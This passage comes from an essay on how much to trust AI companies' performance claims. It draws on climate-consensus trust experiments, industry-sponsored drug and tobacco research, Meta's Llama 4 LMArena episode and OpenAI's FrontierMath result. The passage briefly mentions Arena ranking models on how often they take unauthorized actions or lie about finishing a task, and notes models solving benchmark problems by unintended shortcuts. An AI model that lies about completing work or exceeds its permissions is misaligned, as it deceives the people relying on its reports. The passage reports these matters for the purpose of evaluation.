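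The countries differ more in the row above. If the American 0.04 became the Australian 0.94, her belief would rise from 18% to 24%, even though she would still think untrustworthy scientists were very likely to agree on something false. Her belief drops only because, under the fitted numbers, untrustworthy scientists are anti-reliable and would hardly ever agree on human-caused warming if it were real.

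That is a strange belief about scientists, and the survey didn't ask about it. Cook and Lewandowsky expected this combination to matter little, because people who accept human-caused warming mostly trust climate scientists. But if few people gave answers that could constrain the 0.04 estimate, it may partly be an artifact of the fitting. The network is therefore weak evidence that these Americans reasoned this way.

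### Honest distrust or motivated reasoning

Someone who dislikes regulation may not want human-caused warming to be real, and may decide that climate scientists are untrustworthy because they say it is. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that data of this kind can't distinguish motivated reasoning from people honestly trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible. In both cases, people with certain politics report low trust and resist the message.

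The 2016 experiment is especially open to this objection because people answered the trust questions after seeing the message. Low trust might have led them to reject the message, or they might have rejected it first and then rated the scientists as less trustworthy. The network's arrow from worldview to trust fits either explanation. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus. A better test would measure trust before showing the message, or randomly vary the source given for the same message, so that credibility varied independently of content.

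### How often corrections backfire

A 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler popularized the idea that corrections can backfire. People read mock newspaper articles suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and some of them then read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons.

Larger studies have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, correcting misleading claims by politicians from both parties on 52 issues, and found that no correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier version of the study, with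 36 issues, found one backfire, on Iraqi weapons, which disappeared when the researchers used simpler wording.

These experiments tested something slightly different from Cook and Lewandowsky's. Wood and Porter asked whether people accepted the fact in the correction, for example that the number of abortions fell during President Obama's first term. The corresponding fact in the 2016 study is that climate scientists agree, and the American free-market supporters seem to have accepted it like everyone else. Their reversal came when they went on to infer something about the climate from that agreement.

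A closer comparison is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which had 10,527 participants. A third read about the 97% consensus, a third read the same message with an added statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and the rest read a control message. The 97% message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised belief that humans are the main cause of climate change by only 0.10 standard deviations and had no clear effect on support for public action. Adding the crisis statement did not make the message more effective.

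People on the right and those with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their estimates had been lower. The paper concludes that the message doesn't backfire in these groups. However, its comparisons by trust and politics cover only perceived agreement, so they also don't test the effect on belief, where Cook and Lewandowsky found the reversal. There is some indirect evidence about belief, because people who had underestimated the consensus most also raised their belief in climate change more. The participants came mainly from social media and were relatively young and educated. The 362 Americans among them already put the consensus at 88.5% on average, so the sample probably included few people like those who showed the reversal in 2013.

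Other research on this message gives mixed results for conservatives. Cook and Lewandowsky cite an American study by van der Linden and colleagues in which conservatives moved further toward accepting climate change than liberals did. They suggest that its shorter message, or its use of party affiliation instead of free-market support, might explain the difference. According to the 27-country paper, the most recent meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, found no sign that political ideology changes the message's effect. The American reversal may be real in a small group, but it comes from one modest sample, so it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere. Most people who distrust a source seem to move a little toward its claims, or not at all.

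### A minority that ignores the evidence

A small group that resists the evidence can also prolong a disagreement. Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, simulated a community of 1,000 scientists who start in 1950 with a 1% belief that the climate is changing. Each year they calculate the recent warming trend from the actual temperature record and update by Bayes' rule, using

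likelihood ratio = 10^(trend − bias)

For an unbiased scientist, a trend of 0.02 degrees a year gives a ratio of about 1.05. The scientists tell one another their trends five times before the next year's data arrive.

By about 2000, unbiased scientists were almost certain that the climate was changing, even if they looked at only three years of temperatures at a time. The researchers had to add a bias of 0.015 to produce contrarians who never accepted this, which shrinks the ratio in the example from 1.05 to 1.01. Even with this bias, the ratio rarely falls much below 1 once warming is under way. The contrarians mostly treat warming as almost no evidence of climate change, which is enough to keep them unconvinced through 2017.

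Contrarians had almost no effect on the other scientists when they made up 3% of the community, about the highest estimate of their real share, and spoke in proportion to their numbers. When there were more of them, or they spoke more often, the community took longer to agree but always did. The simulation also included 1,000 members of the public, who never saw the temperatures and heard only how scientists and contrarians interpreted them. The public eventually accepted climate change even if 20% of the messages came from contrarians, but remained unsure when the share was about half, as it might be if journalists gave each side equal space.

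The simulated public gives every speaker the same weight, so differences in trust play no part in this result. Two people could therefore disagree about climate change, or about AI, simply because they hear from different mixtures of people. But the simulation also leaves out political outlook, and its public took much longer to accept climate change than the American public did. The simulated scientists also count the same temperature trend again each time a colleague repeats it, so the date they reach agreement doesn't mean much.

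Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a committed minority of 10% can reverse a majority's opinion. Lewandowsky and colleagues think the majority opinion among their scientists held because the scientists could keep checking the temperatures for themselves.

### Comparing climate scientists with AI companies

The climate experiments distinguish between believing a report and drawing the expected conclusion from it, and the same distinction applies to AI. A forecaster may accept that GPT-6 Astra earned the score OpenAI published and still not think AGI is any closer. To find out whether trust explains her reaction, a survey would need to ask her before the announcement how likely the company would be to make it if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false.

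People have a more obvious reason to distrust companies than to distrust climate scientists. The scientists had no product to sell, unlike the oil companies that disputed their findings, and faking a consensus would have required many researchers in different countries to take part. A company can exaggerate on its own, so it's sensible to discount its claims more heavily than a scientific consensus. But a forecaster would need some special reason to put the chance that a company would announce a real breakthrough as low as the American figure of 0.04.

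The other difference is that climate science had independent evidence. Rising seas, shrinking glaciers and migrating species all pointed to warming, as did the temperature record, so the case for it never depended on one group's word. Forecasters get some independent evidence when outsiders test an AI model that is on sale, but they have none for a company's internal figures or its predictions about AGI. On these questions, most forecasters are like the simulated public, who hear other people's interpretations of data they never see.

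## Industry-funded research on drugs, tobacco and energy

A forecaster who can't check an AI company's figures still has to decide how much to trust them. One way is to start from the average of a reference class, a group of similar cases with a known record. Companies have funded research on their own products for decades, and other researchers have measured how that funding affected the published results. The best measurements concern drugs, because the US government kept its own records of what many company trials found.

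### How often sponsors get favorable results

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies. It found that studies of drugs and medical devices had more favorable results and conclusions when the manufacturer paid for them than when someone else did. The review combined 75 earlier comparisons covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), according to posts quoting the review that were collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research. If 60% of independent studies reported that a product worked, for example, about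 76% of sponsored ones would.

This figure can't show how often a favorable report is wrong, because nobody knows which of the products worked. Companies may also save their money for products that already look promising, which would raise their success rate without any bias. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks of study quality don't explain.

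*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successes more than failures, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a similar pattern in research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 experiments funded only by the drinks industry had an unfavorable outcome, compared with 7 of the 19 that had mixed funding or none from industry.

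### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing the truth behind each report, including reports that were never published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes close to having this information for drug trials. A company that wants a drug approved must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application and say in advance how it will measure success. After the trials, the company gives the FDA the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own analysis.

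Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants to trace 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They searched the medical journals for each trial and asked the manufacturer if they found nothing.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as a success | Published as not a success | Not published |
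|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA judged that 51% had. Journals presented 11 trials as successes even though the FDA had not. In each of them, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the outcome the company chose in advance. The articles highlighted a better result as if it had been the main one, and nine of the 11 left out the original outcome.

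A trial that really succeeded had a 37/38 (97%) chance of being published as a success, and one that didn't had an 11/36 (31%) chance. The likelihood ratio was about 3.2, so a published success was still evidence in the drug's favor. A reader who gave a trial a 30% chance of having succeeded should have raised that to 58% after seeing it reported as a success.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust equals the chance of a yes when the claim is true minus the chance of a yes when it is false. With these figures, trust is 0.974 − 0.306, or about 0.67, and a is about 0.92. So the antidepressant literature behaved like a source that had a two-thirds chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise reported success 92% of the time, whatever had happened. A forecaster who applied these values to the AI company's announcement would go from 30% to 58%, which is closer to Clara's 70% than to David's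 32.5%.

Bias of this size is a reason to discount a reported success, but not nearly enough to treat it as evidence of failure, because failed trials appeared as successes only about a third as often as real successes did. Even if journals had published all 36 failed trials as successes, readers would just have learned nothing from a published success.

Missing reports were much more informative. Only 1 of the 38 successful trials went unpublished, compared with 22 of the 36 others, which made the others about 23 times as likely to go unpublished. A doctor who knew that a trial had taken place but couldn't find a report of it therefore had strong evidence that it hadn't succeeded. The few trials reported as failures had all failed.

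The benefits reported in journals were also exaggerated. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit as the gap between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the spread of their scores. The average benefit was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Cutting the published benefit by a quarter would have been about right on average, but the exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another.

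Publication rates varied just as much between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalyzed the same data, reports that every fluoxetine trial was published but 67% of the bupropion trials were not. The industry average is therefore a poor guide to any one company. The sample also includes only FDA-approved drugs, and companies with worse drugs may have behaved differently. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld their failed trials or journals had rejected them. AI companies publish on their own websites, so journal rejection wouldn't explain results missing there.

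### How the bias gets in

A news release on the Cochrane review, published by Medical Xpress as *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to wording the conclusion. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that sponsored trials do at least as well as independent ones on standard quality checks. They take this to mean that the favorable results don't generally come from fabricated data.

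One common method is to test a company's drug against a poor alternative, or against a good one at the wrong dose, and then truthfully report that the company's drug did better. A careful reader can spot this because the article has to say what the drug was compared with. Readers who go past the summary can also spot spin, where a study's conclusions are more favorable than its results. In six papers that Lundh and colleagues pooled, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a risk ratio of 0.83). Unpublished trials are harder to detect because readers can't tell from the published articles how many others there were. The published reports can all be true and still mislead as a set, as with the company that filmed ten attempts and showed one.

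A company can also get the results it wants by funding researchers who already agree with it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so some cardiologists expected that suppressing it would prevent them. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

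Drug companies paid for the quicker kind of study. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took their money, but the money let him publish more, and he became influential. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. In 1989, a large randomized trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

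In Holman and Bruner's simulation, 20 researchers choose between a drug that works 45% of the time and no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the drug look better or worse than it is. A drug company funds anyone whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points. Funded researchers run more trials, and newcomers tend to adopt the methods of the most productive researchers. Nobody lies, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule on all the results they see. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on no treatment, the better choice. The company had no such influence when all the researchers used the same method from the start.

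In the original model, independent funding made things worse if it went to the most productive researchers, because many of them owed their productivity to the company. It helped if the funder ignored company-funded work. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that this model lets the company know in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. In their version, the company has to learn this from results, and it still misleads the field. Awarding grants at random seemed to counteract the effect.

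This mechanism is hard to capture in a model that defines trust as a judgment about whether a particular source is honest, because a reader could be right that each of these cardiologists is honest and still be misled by the literature as a whole.

### What trial registration changed

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it beforehand, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or to change the definition of success after seeing the data.

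*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

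Kaplan and Irvin think the earlier researchers were free to measure many things and present the best one as their main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure improved significantly, so without registration nearly half might have passed as successes. But every later trial was registered, so the effect of registration can't be separated from anything else that changed around 2000. For example, the easy discoveries may already have been made. Industry money doesn't explain the drop, because companies had contributed funds or medication to 23 of the 25 later trials. These trials were also mainly government-funded, which suggests that researchers pick out their best results even when no company is in charge.

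The comparison is more direct for antidepressants. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 study on 30 trials of four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 successful trials were published as successes. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, 7 were reported as unsuccessful, 6 were never published, and 2 were combined in one article that made them look like a success. Honest reporting of unsuccessful trials had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

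A published success now had a likelihood ratio of 7.5 (15/15 divided by 2/15), which would raise a reader's estimate from 30% to 76%. That ratio is fragile, since one more disguised failure would have lowered it to 5.

The paper's list of trials also suggests that registration helped. Eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials have a registry number, and all eight were published, though two of them appeared in the misleading article. Only one of the seven without a number was published. This evidence is weak, because five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues give registration much of the credit but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting anyway. They also note that the government has failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines built up under the 2007 law.

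### Tobacco companies and Exxon

Drug companies still had a regulator looking at their data, but research on passive smoking shows how much further an industry's influence can go. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking isn't harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only the authors' ties to the industry predicted this conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88. Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

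Authors with industry ties had 88 times the odds of calling passive smoking harmless, which doesn't make them 88 times more likely to do so, as stated in the BMJ item. If 10% of unaffiliated authors reached this conclusion, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of affiliated authors did, or nine times as many. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but an author's ties still nearly determined the conclusion. An affiliated author would presumably have written the same about a harmless product, so a reassuring review from one had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the sensible response was to ignore it.

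The case for anti-reliability is stronger for the whole campaign than for a single article. The European Environment Agency, in a chapter on the tobacco industry's methods, says the industry's main aim was to create controversy about the risks of smoking. The industry paid for favorable research, suppressed or attacked the rest, tried to change the standards for scientific research, and took its own interpretations directly to the press and policymakers. A company with a harmless product has less reason to pay for all that, so the size of the effort could reasonably have made an observer more worried about smoking.

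Exxon's own climate science was good. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. They compared the 16 temperature projections they found, reported between 1977 and 2003, with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, which matched independent projections of the period within the margin of error. Yet most of the public communications from Mobil and the merged ExxonMobil that the three researchers had studied earlier promoted doubt about climate change.

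Supran and colleagues are not neutral about the company, and they disclose that two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry and supported divestment campaigns. Anyone can still check their central comparison by setting the company's old projections beside the temperature record.

Some of Exxon's accurate projections were public all along, since five of the 12 documents that contained them were papers in the scientific literature. A reader who trusted everything from Exxon equally would have misjudged either its papers or its public statements. Similarly, an AI developer's technical reports might deserve much more trust than its executives' remarks about AGI.

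### Whether AI companies belong in the same class

AI developers have at least as much money at stake as drug companies, and similar control over the evidence. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor. When an AI company tests its own model, it likewise runs the test and keeps the records. It also decides which rival models to include in the comparison and how much computing its own model may use. Like the heartbeat studies, benchmarks measure something quick and cheap to test in place of what people want to know, such as whether a model can do a job for a year.

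Antidepressant makers knew that the FDA had their data, whatever the journals printed. AI companies have more freedom in this respect, because nobody outside a company has a full list of the tests it ran. As a result, nobody can calculate for AI the ratio that Turner and colleagues' data give for antidepressants. The ratio for AI could be lower than 3.2.

However, AI models are easier for customers and rivals to check than drugs. A programmer can often find out in an afternoon whether a model completes the tasks she cares about. Doctors depended on published trials of antidepressants because the average benefit is too small to notice reliably in a few patients, many of whom would have improved on a placebo. Rivals can run a public benchmark on a competitor's model within days of its release, whereas checking a drug takes another trial with hundreds of patients. A company that expects to be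 caught has less reason to exaggerate. Some AI companies also publish warnings about their own models, which the tobacco industry spent decades avoiding. These warnings are some reason to trust the companies, even if they are partly marketing.

These objections are strong for public benchmark scores of models already on sale, where even the trials of newer antidepressants may be too pessimistic a comparison. Customers and rivals cannot test internal figures or unreleased models, so the objections are weak for those claims, and the older antidepressant trials seem a better starting point, with some allowance for the lack of a regulator.

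Clara and David could both cite history to defend how much they trust developers' results. If she is thinking of the newer antidepressants and he is thinking of tobacco, the same announcement raises her forecast from 30% to 76% and leaves his at 30%. He would have much less historical support for going below 30%, because he would need evidence that AI companies make bigger claims when their models are worse, and the drug trials show the opposite pattern.

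## Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score earned by a different, unreleased version. Outsiders noticed within two days, and within a week the public leaderboard showed the released version ranked far lower, but the advertised score had already been in the headlines.

### How LMArena ranks models

LMArena, which started as Chatbot Arena and now goes by Arena, asks the public to compare models. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents, so LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it gives each model a strength π, with

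probability that A beats B = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

LMArena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a points scale like the one used in chess. Leaving ties aside, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

The LMArena ranking became popular because fixed multiple-choice tests no longer reflected how people used chatbots. Its users also ask new questions every day, which in principle makes it harder to train a model for the test. Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that billions of dollars of investment now depended on its scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

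LMArena votes measure which answer people prefer, and the voters aren't typical of everyone who uses AI. Singh and colleagues say the voters lean toward software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Prompts also couldn't exceed 12,000 characters. A high rank is therefore limited evidence that a model could do a professional's job, even if nobody has gamed the leaderboard.

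### Meta's announcement and what followed

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday, April 5, 2025. In its announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the headline of *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*, Beebom said the new models had beaten GPT-4o and Grok 3 on LMArena.

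The experimental version differed from the one developers could download. According to ATL FM News, several AI researchers pointed this out on X and found a chart on Meta's website in which the company described the tested model as "optimized for conversationality." So Meta had disclosed that it tested a special version, but readers had to notice the word "experimental" and guess that it meant unreleased. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that voters might have liked the version's detailed, neatly formatted answers. The version dropped from second to fifth when LMArena's "style control" setting adjusted for presentation.

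The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes LMArena as saying, two days after the release, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the version on its leaderboard had been customized to please human voters. LMArena promised to change its rules so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible. Wiggers's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* reports that LMArena also apologized and scored the released version. By April 11 that version ranked 32nd, according to a post on X reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models.

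Meta didn't dispute any of this. Its spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena." But Meta denied a more serious allegation, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Neowin reported that an executive had rejected claims that Meta manipulated the model to get higher scores. Some outsiders couldn't reproduce Meta's results, and Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed this to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

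In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Meta's team had raised its scores by entering different versions in different tests. LeCun was a senior insider, though he was also criticizing Meta's direction and leaving to start his own company. His statement is good evidence that Meta chose its test versions to raise its scores, which Gabriel's talk of experiments had left open. The separate allegation that Meta trained on the test answers remains unproven, and the quoted remarks don't support it.

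### The best of 27 versions

Meta had tried many versions on LMArena before the launch. At the time, the AI newsletter thezvi published a suspicion that there had been at least seven. Singh and colleagues later counted 27 in March alone, plus 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. They collected random matchups from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had developed them. This method is approximate because models can misidentify their developers. They also found 10 private versions from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from any university.

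A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each score differs a little from the model's true level because it rests on a limited number of votes. A single score has about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 is that high is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true level.

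The number of points a developer gains by testing many versions and choosing the best score depends on how much the scores vary, and LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree about that. The lead researchers, who work at the AI company Cohere, submitted one of its models to LMArena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best score among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, so that figure implies a standard deviation of about 5. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 versions adds about 50 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 27.

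| Basis for the estimate | Standard deviation | Average gain from the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena's analysis | 5 points | 10 points |
| Two copies of Cohere's model | 11 points | 22 points |
| Singh and colleagues' simulation | 27 points | 54 points |

The simulation is the weakest of the three. LMArena objects that the researchers chose its spread arbitrarily, and the paper reports the result inconsistently, since its summary of the findings says that just 10 versions add about 100 points. LMArena is also right that the scores of Cohere's two copies are within each other's margins of error and so don't show a real difference. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have moved up past four other models.

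Luck probably explains only a small part of Maverick's fall. Cohere's two copies were 17 points apart with four models between them, and two versions of a larger Cohere model were 38 points apart with nine between them, or roughly four points per place. If the spacing was similar higher on the leaderboard, a drop of 30 places would be about 120 points, more than twice the largest gain in the table. Most of the gap must then have come from differences between the two versions, presumably the tuning for conversation.

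LMArena argues that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model. That is true only if the company releases the version that won, and Meta didn't. LMArena also argues that the effect of luck disappears as new people vote. This is right in the long run, but companies announce their scores on launch day, before those votes come in. As a partial remedy, LMArena planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

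### Who gets the voters' questions

A company whose model appears on LMArena can also collect the questions that users ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) shared 29.7%. To test whether training on this data helps, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without LMArena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with one of Meta's older models, and the copy trained on 70% LMArena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (65.9%, compared with 66.5% for the first).

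LMArena replies that this experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure what human voters would do. This is a reasonable objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still makes it plausible that a company could climb the leaderboard without making its model better at anything else. LMArena says the shares are unequal because it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and because the biggest companies often have several of those models.

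The two sides also disagree about whether LMArena favored large companies. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that only some developers knew about. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many versions as LMArena has room for. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere competes with the companies it was criticizing, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the study began after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. But even if the policy was open to everyone, it could have helped mainly the companies that knew to use it.

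### From university project to company

LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 release. In May it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to Génération-NT's *LMArena devient incontournable dans l'évaluation des IA*. That September it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In January, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. By June its sales were running at $100 million a year, The Next Web reported. It later raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*.

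The title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* makes the conflict of interest plain. The defenses the article reports are "structural neutrality" and the argument that live votes are harder to game than a fixed test. Arena describes itself as the neutral third party that AI needs and has begun ranking models on how often they take unauthorized actions or lie about finishing a task.

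Arena has a commercial reason to stay honest, since developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody believed. It also has a reason to avoid offending the few large developers that can pay for evaluations. Arena publicly criticized Meta in 2025, but it had no paid product then, so this is weak evidence of how it would act now. None of the criticism of Arena includes evidence that payment has changed a ranking. Still, it is safer for a forecaster not to treat an Arena score as fully independent of the company that quotes it.

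### What one company's conduct says about the others

Suppose Clara and David now both think that any given AI company has a 20% chance of gaming its launch scores. They then learn that Meta did it. Clara was already sure that about one company in five behaves this way, so learning that Meta is one of them leaves her estimate for OpenAI at 20%.

David wasn't sure how common the practice was. He thought there was a 20% chance that it was normal, with 80% of companies doing it, and an 80% chance that it was rare, with 5% doing it. His initial estimate for any one company was therefore also 20%. But Meta's conduct is 16 times as likely if the practice is normal, so he now thinks there is an 80% chance that it is. His estimate for OpenAI rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 65%.

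Clara's trust in OpenAI is still 80%, while David's has dropped to 35%. Suppose OpenAI then announced the engineering result from the earlier example, and both thought an unreliable company would do so 90% of the time. Clara's confidence in the result would rise from 30% to 70%, and David's only to 41%. Neither has misread the Meta case. They differ because Clara assumes that companies' choices are separate, while David assumes that companies share pressures and habits. On David's assumption, good behavior by one company should also raise his trust in others. If he had found that Meta didn't game its scores, his estimate that OpenAI is unreliable should have fallen from 20% to about 9%.

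Some evidence supports Clara's view. Singh and colleagues counted far more versions tested by Meta than by anyone else, and ATL FM News wrote that AI companies don't typically customize their models for LMArena. But outsiders would rarely know if companies did this, and the count covers the months just before Meta's launch, so it may understate what other companies do before their own launches.

Singh and colleagues give an example that supports David's view. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th and Google took it back on the 21st. They doubt this could happen unless Google was testing several versions at once. Reiter (2025), a researcher who writes about AI evaluation, accuses OpenAI of gaming a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, because an outsider who ran OpenAI's o1 model got much lower scores than the company had reported.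 Reiter concedes that OpenAI's changes to the test might be justifiable, and a different harness can produce such a gap without dishonesty.

How far to generalize also depends on the practice. Several large companies tested versions privately, and LMArena allowed it, so it makes sense to take some points off any launch-day Arena score that a company picked from many. Meta is the only company established here to have advertised the score of a version that customers couldn't get. David can expect the same from OpenAI or Google only if he assumes that companies that share the milder habit are also likely to share the more serious one.

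## OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath benchmark

Outsiders caught Meta quickly because anyone could download the released model and compare it with the one on the leaderboard. OpenAI's claim about o3 was harder to check. On December 20, 2024, the company said o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems of which earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI hadn't released o3 yet, and few people knew that the company had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers.

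### Problems with answers that a program can check

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. The problems are original, so they can't be in a model's training data unless someone leaks them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python program that must return the right answer, often a whole number, within 30 seconds.

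This makes grading automatic, but the reasoning is never checked. The mathematician Jay Pantone found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each solved one of his problems with a numerical shortcut he hadn't intended, as Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved another problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. The rules allow models to look up papers, but this isn't quite what the author meant to test.

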